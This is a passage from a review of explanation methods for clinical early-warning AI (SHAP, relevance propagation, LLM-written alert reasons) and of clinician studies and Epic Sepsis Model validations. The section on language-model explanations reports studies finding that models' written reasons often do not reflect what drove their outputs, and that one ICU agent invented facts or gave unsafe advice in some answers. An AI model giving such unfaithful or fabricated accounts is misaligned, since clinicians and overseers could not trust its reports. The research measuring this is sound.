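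where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. Negative weights count as zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three others. The first gets 6, the second gets 2 and the third gets nothing. Every unit adds up what it receives and passes it on in the same way. At the last step, into the readings themselves, the shares depend on the squared weights instead. No relevance disappears on the way, so the amounts that reach the readings add up to the original output.

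Ignoring negative contributions keeps the explanation short, but it hides the evidence against the alert. If a normal lactate lowered a patient's estimated risk of sepsis, the clinician would see it as irrelevant rather than reassuring.

The screen shows the clinician the patient's risk and a timeline of the ten most relevant measurements. Each reading is a dot, coloured on a scale from blue for unusually low to red for unusually high, and larger dots are more relevant. For one patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, the three most relevant measurements were fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin, a blood protein. The patient's breathing and pulse had not risen towards the end of the day, but the later dots were larger, so the network was giving recent readings more weight.

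A second display averages relevance over all patients who had the condition. For kidney injury, high creatinine and a low filtration rate stand out. Clinicians would expect both, which helps check that the model has not learned something absurd. But the researchers had defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, so the explanation partly repeats the definition.

### How accurate xAI-EWS was, and whether anyone used it

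The researchers tested the models at fixed times before each condition began. A preprint with the same title (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) lists the AUROC for each of five test samples, and the table below gives the averages. The last two columns show the sepsis results for MEWS (the older points score) and for a gradient-boosted model that used only six vital signs.

| Hours before onset | xAI-EWS, sepsis | xAI-EWS, kidney injury | xAI-EWS, lung injury | MEWS, sepsis | Vital-sign model, sepsis |
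|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

xAI-EWS kept a clear lead over MEWS, but a day before sepsis it was less than 0.03 ahead of the vital-sign model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative for rare conditions, fell from 0.43 at the onset of sepsis to 0.08 a day earlier. Most alerts raised that early would be false. The test also starts from an onset that the researchers already knew, whereas ward software has to run hour after hour on patients who may never become ill.

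The team tested xAI-EWS only on past records, and no clinician received an alert, so the study did not test whether the system affects patients' outcomes. Emergency physicians inspected the explanations, but the paper contains no measurements of how good they found them. No later outcome trial of the system seems to have appeared. Three of the eight authors, including Lauritsen, worked for the company Enversion.

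A 2021 review, *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, found that the studies it covered focused on building models and did not examine how to communicate the results to clinicians. It cited xAI-EWS as a promising exception, but noted that measuring how useful explanations are is a difficult, unsolved problem.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that relevance propagation and five other methods all explain a prediction by giving each input a number, with the numbers adding up to roughly the prediction. They proved that only one set of numbers meets three conditions: the numbers add up exactly to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs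 are.

The solution is the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing winnings fairly among players who cooperated. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP. For input i out of n inputs,

φᵢ = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ],

where f(S) is the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. The factorials look forbidding, but the calculation is an average. Add the inputs to the model one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when input i arrives, and average that change over every possible order.

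In an invented model with two inputs, the baseline predicted risk, with neither input known, is 2%. The predicted risk is 6% if all that is known is that the patient is breathing fast, 5% if all that is known is that lactate is raised, and 15% if both are known.

| Order | Added by breathing | Added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
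| Average | 7 | 6 |

The method attributes 7 percentage points to breathing and 6 to lactate, which together account for the 13-point rise from 2% to 15%. On their own, the two findings would add only 4 and 3 points. The other 6 points come from the combination, which is more worrying than either finding alone, and the method splits them equally.

Without the information about breathing, the risk would fall by 10 points rather than 7, because lactate alone gives a risk of 5%.

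The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so 33 inputs have more than eight billion. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model. Lauritsen and colleagues preferred relevance propagation partly because it is fast, needing only a fixed number of passes through the network. SHAP is also fast for gradient-boosted trees, which have an exact shortcut. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) used this shortcut in MedROAD V3, a system tested on past records from cardiac intensive care. Each explanation took about 2.6 milliseconds.

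Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The choice of those patients affects the explanation. Boulanger compared each case with 100 randomly chosen five-minute periods from the training records. When he drew a different 100, about 4.65 of the top five inputs stayed the same on average. That is fairly stable, but a clinician could occasionally see a different list for the same patient and risk.

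### Models that need no separate explanation

A points score is designed to be easy to read. For the man with a chest infection described earlier, the column of NEWS points is the whole calculation. The points are added together, so their order doesn't matter and there is no combined effect to divide among the measurements.

Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, is nearly as transparent. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." They show that if the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value for the weighted sum is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

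Models that are easier to read can be less accurate. Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, predicted which emergency patients at three Mayo Clinic hospitals would need admission. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.802 and the best boosted-tree model 0.870. This gap overstates the loss of accuracy, because they gave logistic regression little tuning and coded categories such as the patient's complaint as whole numbers, so complaint 8 counted twice as much as complaint 4 in its weighted sum, which is meaningless. Boulanger made a fairer comparison by giving the simple and complex models the same 86 inputs. Logistic regression reached 0.758, against 0.816 for a combination of three more complex models, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates almost as well as the combination's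 did.

A hospital could reasonably accept that loss in return for a score whose workings anyone can check. But a nurse cannot take in 86 logistic regression weights at a glance, and the weights are still only statistical associations.

### What an attribution leaves out

An attribution describes how the model calculated the risk. In MedROAD, Boulanger examined 180 periods when the risk was above an alert threshold. In 42% of them, the input with the largest attribution described the patient's care or record-keeping, most often the time since admission to intensive care. In another 23%, it was a marker that a measurement was missing, usually lactate. These attributions may describe the calculation accurately, but a doctor at the bedside learns very little from them about what is wrong with the patient.

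The most influential input in the Mayo Clinic model was the urgency level that the triage nurse had already assigned. An explanation that lists this level first mostly repeats the nurse's judgement to her colleagues.

Credit also shifts between inputs that carry the same information. Laboratories calculate the kidney filtration rate from creatinine, and xAI-EWS uses both. Suppose two models make the same predictions, but one relies only on creatinine and gives it 8 points, while the other relies equally on both inputs and gives each 4. If fast breathing has 5 points in both models, the first display lists creatinine first and the second lists breathing first. Boulanger found an extreme case in his own system, where a programming error had put one number into two columns, so neither column's attribution meant anything by itself.

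The same problem can affect whole groups of inputs. Of MedROAD's 86 inputs, 29 recorded only how staff had documented and managed the patient. A model using only those 29 had an AUROC of 0.767, but removing them from the full model lowered its AUROC only from 0.815 to 0.808. Two versions of the system could therefore rank patients almost equally well but produce very different explanations.

An attribution also does not identify the treatment that would help. Fast breathing gets the same 7 points whether it comes from pneumonia, a clot in the lung or heart failure, which need different drugs. Raised lactate is often a sign of poor circulation, and lowering it without restoring the circulation would not help the patient. To recommend a treatment, developers need to model what happens to similar patients with and without it, which is a separate task from explaining a risk.

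A more basic gap in MedROAD is that its alerts combine three models, but the software calculates attributions only for the boosted trees. The explanation can be exact for that model and still miss what pushed the combined risk over the threshold.

### What attributions are good for

The best case for attributions is that they help people find mistakes. If an alert attributes nearly all of a patient's risk to one oxygen saturation reading of 71%, but he is sitting up and chatting, the nurse can check the sensor on his finger in seconds. Without the attribution, she would have to search the whole record for the suspect reading or call a doctor unnecessarily. This works only for errors that raise the predicted risk, because a faulty reading that looks normal may prevent an alert, leaving no explanation to inspect.

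Attributions can also show when an alert mainly reflects what staff were already doing, such as ordering a blood test. The responder may then ask the team before starting a new assessment.

Explanations may help developers more than nurses. Lauritsen and colleagues discussed their results with emergency clinicians throughout development to check that the models had learned some established medical relationships. Attributions also showed that MedROAD relied heavily on record-keeping data. Boulanger then measured the effect of removing those inputs and concluded that a version based only on physiology would be better to test in a prospective study. A nurse with one explanation and a patient to see can't examine hundreds of explanations and rerun the model, as a developer can. Experiments with clinicians would be needed to find out whether explanations improve decisions at the bedside.

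### Reasons written by language models

Some recent systems use a language model to write the reason for an alert in prose, because one clinician would not describe a patient to another with a list of inputs and numbers.

MedROAD sends its five largest attributions to Claude, Anthropic's language model, with instructions to write three sentences naming the two most important physiological causes of the risk. The tested version introduced errors before the language model wrote anything. It labelled all five inputs as physiological, including time spent in intensive care, and described every input that measured a change as "rising", even when the value was falling. The resulting texts named the input with the largest attribution in only 45% of cases. Boulanger rightly declines to treat that figure as a measure of the language model's honesty, because the model was told to name physiological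 causes and the input with the largest attribution was often not physiological.

Automatic checks did not solve the problem. One compared the numbers in each text with the numbers supplied, so it could not catch a falling blood test result described as rising. Together the checks rejected seven of the 180 texts, all wrongly. Four were rejected because they mentioned white blood cells and the software mistook "white" for a description of the patient's race.

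In MedROAD, a statistical model produces the risk, and the prose can be checked against the attributions. Monitoring agents don't allow this check, because a language model both makes the decision and writes the reason. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built one called ICUGuardian and replayed 100 past intensive-care stays to it hour by hour. One language-model agent keeps notes on the patient's condition. Another uses the notes and the latest data to propose alerts, each with a written reason, and fixed rules then block repeated alerts.

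ICUGuardian gave timely warning of 78.7% of 61 treatment starts, such as a patient going onto a ventilator, and raised 271 alerts. The same language model working as a single agent, without the structured memory, caught 41.0% with 876 alerts. Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 46 of ICUGuardian's alerts and approved of the timing in 82.6% of their assessments. ICUGuardian also answered questions about patients, including why it had raised an alert. An automated grader found a serious failure, such as an invented fact or unsafe advice, in 7.4% of those answers.

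These are good results on past records, but none of them measures whether the written reason triggered the alert. Detection got worse when Yang and colleagues removed the agent that keeps the notes. This gives some indirect evidence that the notes matter in general, but it doesn't show that the reason attached to any one alert triggered it.

Expert review also cannot show whether an explanation reflects why the model produced its output, because a medically sound explanation may have had nothing to do with that output. Reviewers can still catch poor medical reasoning. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a senior endocrinologist's review of a few written risk explanations. Some closely matched expert reasoning, while others sounded plausible but stressed weak or irrelevant signs.

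A direct test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six language models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical facts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted those facts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

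That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. If a patient has four signs of sepsis, deleting one should not change the diagnosis, even if the model used all four. Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%), and took this to suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a model close to guessing changes its answer easily. Several of the models were small or old by late 2026, and exam questions are very different from patient records.

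Newer models did better on a different test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, some describing patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the first model's written explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the second model's errors. For example, a rise in correct predictions from 80% to 86% would remove 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

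A model's written reasons contain some information about how it behaves, though far from all of it. About 6% to 8% of the strongest models' explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues used short patient descriptions and yes-or-no questions, so the rate could be higher or lower for an agent working through days of records.

Until someone measures whether the readings an agent cites drive its alerts, a hospital should treat the agent's written reason as a suggestion about what to check. A nurse can confirm the cited readings in the record. Developers could apply the deletion test to the alerts by removing the cited readings together, rerunning the agent several times and counting how often the alert disappears.

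## What clinicians do with explanations: the Queensland interviews and related experiments

Whether these explanations improve care depends on what clinicians do with them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses two different explanations of the same correct prediction. Few minded that the explanations differed, as long as the prediction was right. Experiments that measured clinicians' decisions provide little evidence that explanations help them notice when the software is wrong.

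### Two explanations for one correct alert

The software shown in the interviews predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will trigger a hospital's existing early warning score. Its developers used records from a large Queensland hospital. The participants came from five Australian states and territories and saw a prototype containing real patient data.

One screen listed the patients at risk and showed the selected patient's vital signs over the past 24 hours. Another showed that patient's predicted risk and the three factors that contributed most to it, in order of size. The researchers calculated the contributions with two attribution methods, so each prediction had two lists of factors.

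For the first patient, the top factor in one list was the vital sign that triggered the early warning score, but the other list left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently. Rahman and colleagues treated a match with the trigger as a sign that an explanation was correct. This tests whether a list makes clinical sense, but it can't show which list better describes the model's calculation. A model could, for example, predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising pulse several hours earlier.

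Six of the 14 participants said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because staff would still have to find out what was happening to the patient. Twelve saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, taking into account everything else they knew. If staff use explanations this way, a disagreement between two lists does little harm, since either list would prompt them to review the patient.

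Three participants worried that ambiguous factors would confuse staff, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could "make me less certain". Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning, which could make explanations least persuasive when the clinician is mistaken.

Participants thought explanations would help most with complicated patients. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, unlike telling pneumonia apart from chronic lung disease. Two thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff. Ten wanted useful clinical information, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine facts. A senior nurse pointed out that everyone already knows a longer stay brings more complications. Yet time since admission often had the largest attribution in MedROAD, the intensive-care system described earlier. A junior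 nurse wanted the alert to name suspected sepsis rather than just a temperature or heart rate. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to decide whom to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when staff are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once they have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the interviews recorded only what participants expected. Eleven had used decision support, none of it based on AI, and the other three had used only paper charts. The researchers interviewed each participant once, so they could not observe trust changing over time.

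Fourteen interviews can show the reasons clinicians give for trusting or doubting an alert, but not how common each reason is. The researchers started with people they had worked with and asked for further contacts. They counted how many participants raised each point, but a participant who didn't say the factors were confusing may still have found them so. All 14 worked in intensive care, while many people who receive ward alerts do not.

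The more serious gap is that no scenario paired an explanation with a wrong prediction. Participants could accept conflicting explanations as long as the alert was right, but a ward nurse doesn't yet know whether it is. Rahman and colleagues recommend that future studies include plausible predictions that conflict with the clinician's own reasoning.

Another interview study has the same gap. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three explanations of one warning about worsening heart failure. Most preferred a chart of SHAP values. They also liked counterfactuals, which describe how the patient's results would have to change for the predicted risk to fall, because these seemed to suggest an action, but Haas and colleagues advise caution in deriving treatment from counterfactuals. The participants found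 the third type, a short rule sufficient to produce the prediction, too superficial.

### Acceptance of the advice

An explanation might make clinicians more willing to accept an alert, help them detect its errors, change how fast they respond, or change the treatment they choose. Researchers have often measured acceptance, with conflicting results.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that doctors moved further toward software's advice when it came with an explanation. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians decided which blood products to order before surgery, then saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Senior doctors moved 34% of the way from their first answer to the software's when they saw the advice alone, 57% with SHAP values, and 73% with both.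 For residents, the figures were 51%, 59% and 73%.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found no such effect among 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with the recommendation plus a list of the most important inputs. Compared with doses chosen without advice, the recommendation alone changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation changed it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with and without the explanation.

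The type of explanation may account for part of the difference. The format that worked best for the blood orders included a clinical interpretation, whereas the sepsis doctors saw only a list of inputs. Several of these doctors complained that the inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. The sepsis doctors may also have already given the recommendation as much weight as they were going to.

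Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful the explanations were. The ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, which is a reason for caution about the opinions in both interview studies. By contrast, in a smaller experiment by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and those who said the explanations had helped did tend to become more accurate. But they gave their opinions after finishing the task, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

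Accepting advice more often improves decisions only when the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported better decisions with explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the software improves their accuracy.

Even with a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice, an explanation can increase the number of correct decisions while clinicians catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians who accept 70% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, follow 56 correct answers and reject 6 wrong ones, so they make 62 correct decisions. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, they follow 64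 correct answers and reject 4 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, found a pattern compatible with this. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase. Their effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

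### Detection of errors

In the largest direct test of error detection, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations, which highlighted areas of the X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

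The clinicians were right in 73.0% of their diagnoses without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations did not reliably reduce that harm. Results with the biased model were 2.3 points better with explanations than without, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may still have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the whole loss.

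The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighted areas made it clear that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted rib may just seem strange to a busy doctor who has no reason to suspect that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age.

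Accuracy fell by 9.1 points with explanations and by 11.3 points without them, so the experiment is evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians, not that they made matters worse. Critics of explanations sometimes overstate this result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper arguing for a move away from explanations, cites the 9.1-point fall while discussing the counterproductive effects of transparency.

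Other experiments suggest that the prediction usually has more effect than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

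The ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues had a similar average result but large differences between individuals. The model's prediction cut the clinicians' mean error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations, which matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans, reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate after seeing explanations. A hospital can't use an average from ten people to predict which of its staff would improve, and a clinician who agrees with 98% of a model's answers provides little check on its errors.

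Explanations written by a language model may be especially persuasive to people without medical training. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. With written explanations, lay people deferred more to the software, whereas experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But professional training does not always protect against wrong advice. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the software when it was wrong.

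Doctors were much better at rejecting dangerous advice in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for six patients with sepsis. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation. The researchers had invented the advice and made it unsafe for two of each doctor's six patients, for example by recommending a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

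The doctors said they would stop the software from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe doses, they would either stop the software or ask for a senior opinion. Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped them reject unsafe doses. These errors were probably easier to recognise than a biased diagnosis of pneumonia, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had already committed to their own doses.

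*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. They fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the individual explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that doctors had relied more on explanations to reject unsafe advice, but acknowledge that they had too few participants to rule it out. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of whether doctors use an explanation, since a single glance at an implausible reason could be enough to make a doctor reject a dose.

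### Speed of response

The two experiments that timed decisions found little sign that explanations slow clinicians down by giving them more to read. Doctors choosing sepsis doses took 79 seconds per case with an AI recommendation alone, and 83 seconds both with an added explanation and with no advice. Those estimating fetal age took 17.2 seconds per image with the prediction and 19.6 seconds with the explanation. Neither increase was statistically significant.

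These times start when the clinician begins looking at the case. None of the experiments measured the time that matters on a ward, which is how long it takes someone to notice the alert, reach the patient and start treatment. An explanation might shorten that time by convincing a nurse to go at once, or lengthen it by encouraging her to search the record first.

### Choice of treatment

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues recorded 24 American intensive-care clinicians thinking aloud as they chose treatments for four real sepsis cases. The treatment advice they saw came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by vital signs and test results, then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers chose cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had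 done for similar patients.

Each clinician treated the first patient without AI, the second with a plain-text recommendation, the third with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and the fourth with a recommendation and a chart ranking five alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than as plain text, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Yet they chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

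Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so the improvement in the ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool. Each percentage is also based on only 24 decisions, too few to exclude a moderate effect on treatment.

The recordings show why agreement with the software is a crude measure of its influence. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected it completely, depending on how sure they were, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve, whom the researchers call negotiators, often took the parts they liked. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Such a decision counts as disagreement, although the software may have influenced it.

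A SHAP chart could also lead a clinician to reject the advice. One doctor asked why a low level of urea, a waste product in the blood, should be a reason to start fluids rather than a vasopressor, and went against the recommendation after finding no answer. The chart could not have answered the question, because Sivaraman and colleagues had used SHAP to explain why the model put the patient in a particular group, not why it recommended one treatment for that group. The chart of alternatives came closer to answering it.

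*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a later study of clinicians choosing between fluids and vasopressors. When clinicians agreed with the AI's information, they had usually already made a plan and took it as confirmation. Less often, a clinician without a plan adopted the AI's. Confirmation does not change the treatment, but it can affect care by making a doctor act with more confidence, and it could strengthen a mistaken plan.

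In all these sepsis experiments, the software recommended a treatment, which most ward alerts do not do. The experiments therefore do not show whether a doctor would treat a patient differently because the explanation in a general deterioration alert listed fast breathing and low oxygen. They also could not measure whether patients would have done better, because the cases were old records or simulations.

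### The dispute over whether explanations are needed

Haas and colleagues set out the case for explanations. Clinicians are responsible for their decisions, so they need to be able to compare a model's reasoning with their own knowledge and overrule the model when its reasoning makes no sense. Explanations may also give them enough confidence to use an accurate tool that they would otherwise ignore. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems, which include many medical uses of AI, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their outputs and intervene.

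In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations. They argued that current explanation methods can give false assurance about individual predictions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead. Nicolson and colleagues quote them as favouring "rigorous internal and external validation" as the more direct way to achieve the goals of explainability. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

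Validation measures how a model performs on average, but a nurse has to decide about one patient. A model that is right in most hospitals may still fail on a patient with an unusual condition or a faulty sensor. Supporters of explanations can argue that clinicians could use them to catch such errors, which Haas and colleagues call "local plausibility checking". But the Michigan experiment shows that clinicians given an explanation will not necessarily use it to find the error.

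That failure may depend on the kind of explanation. To judge a highlighted area on an X-ray, a doctor has to work out which feature in it influenced the model's output. A ward alert that names a suspect reading, like the low oxygen saturation in the earlier example, may make errors easier to spot, but none of the studies above tested this.

The two positions also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Explanations can be part of validation, as they were for MedROAD, and a developer could have noticed a problem from the highlighted bones that failed to alert clinicians in Michigan. Clinicians also say that evidence matters to their trust. Nine participants in the Australian interviews raised it, and one doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed all the clinicians in a similar hospital. The doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment rated evidence from randomised trials as more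 important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence.

Explanations are less necessary for deterioration alerts than for treatment advice. A nurse who receives an unexplained alert can examine the patient for evidence independent of the model. A doctor who receives a dose recommendation without an explanation has no equally quick way to check it, although 11 of the 24 clinicians in the American sepsis study said they would want further bedside assessment, such as an ultrasound scan, to help them decide.

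A hospital should therefore insist that alerts be validated, whether or not they come with explanations, and should not assume that the explanations guard against errors without testing whether they do. A suitable experiment would randomly assign ward nurses to receive alerts with or without explanations, include false alerts as well as true ones, and record how quickly the nurses reached the patient and what they did.

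## False alarms and alert fatigue: the Epic Sepsis Model

In most of these experiments, clinicians judged a few cases one at a time. But ward staff receive alerts throughout a shift, most of them false, and may stop paying attention to them. The Epic Sepsis Model, a separate product from the Epic Deterioration Index, brought this problem to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. It uses logistic regression to give every patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hospitals adopted it widely before outside researchers had properly tested it.

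### The test at Michigan

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6.

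| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives a figure of 15 for a policy of one alert per patient, but the counts in the table support eight. If staff instead re-evaluated a patient every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

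Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model caught. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. An alert could most plausibly have helped those 183, and the model flagged 38 hospital stays for each of them. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway. Together, these figures give a total of roughly 870 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, of whom the model flagged about a fifth.

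### Accuracy before and after treatment began

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to how Epic labelled its training data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

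*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital to measure the effect of this, taking each patient's highest score in each of three periods.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
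| Only those that also came before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Most of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from scores calculated after a clinician had begun to act.

The AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, probably understates the model's performance a little. A patient without sepsis may stay for days, which gives the score many chances to peak, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours of scores before the first order. The record also contains less information that early. Even so, an alert with a sensitivity of 20% before anyone has acted helps staff very little.

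Results varied at other hospitals. Across external validations, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments in Texas, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

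### Epic's reply

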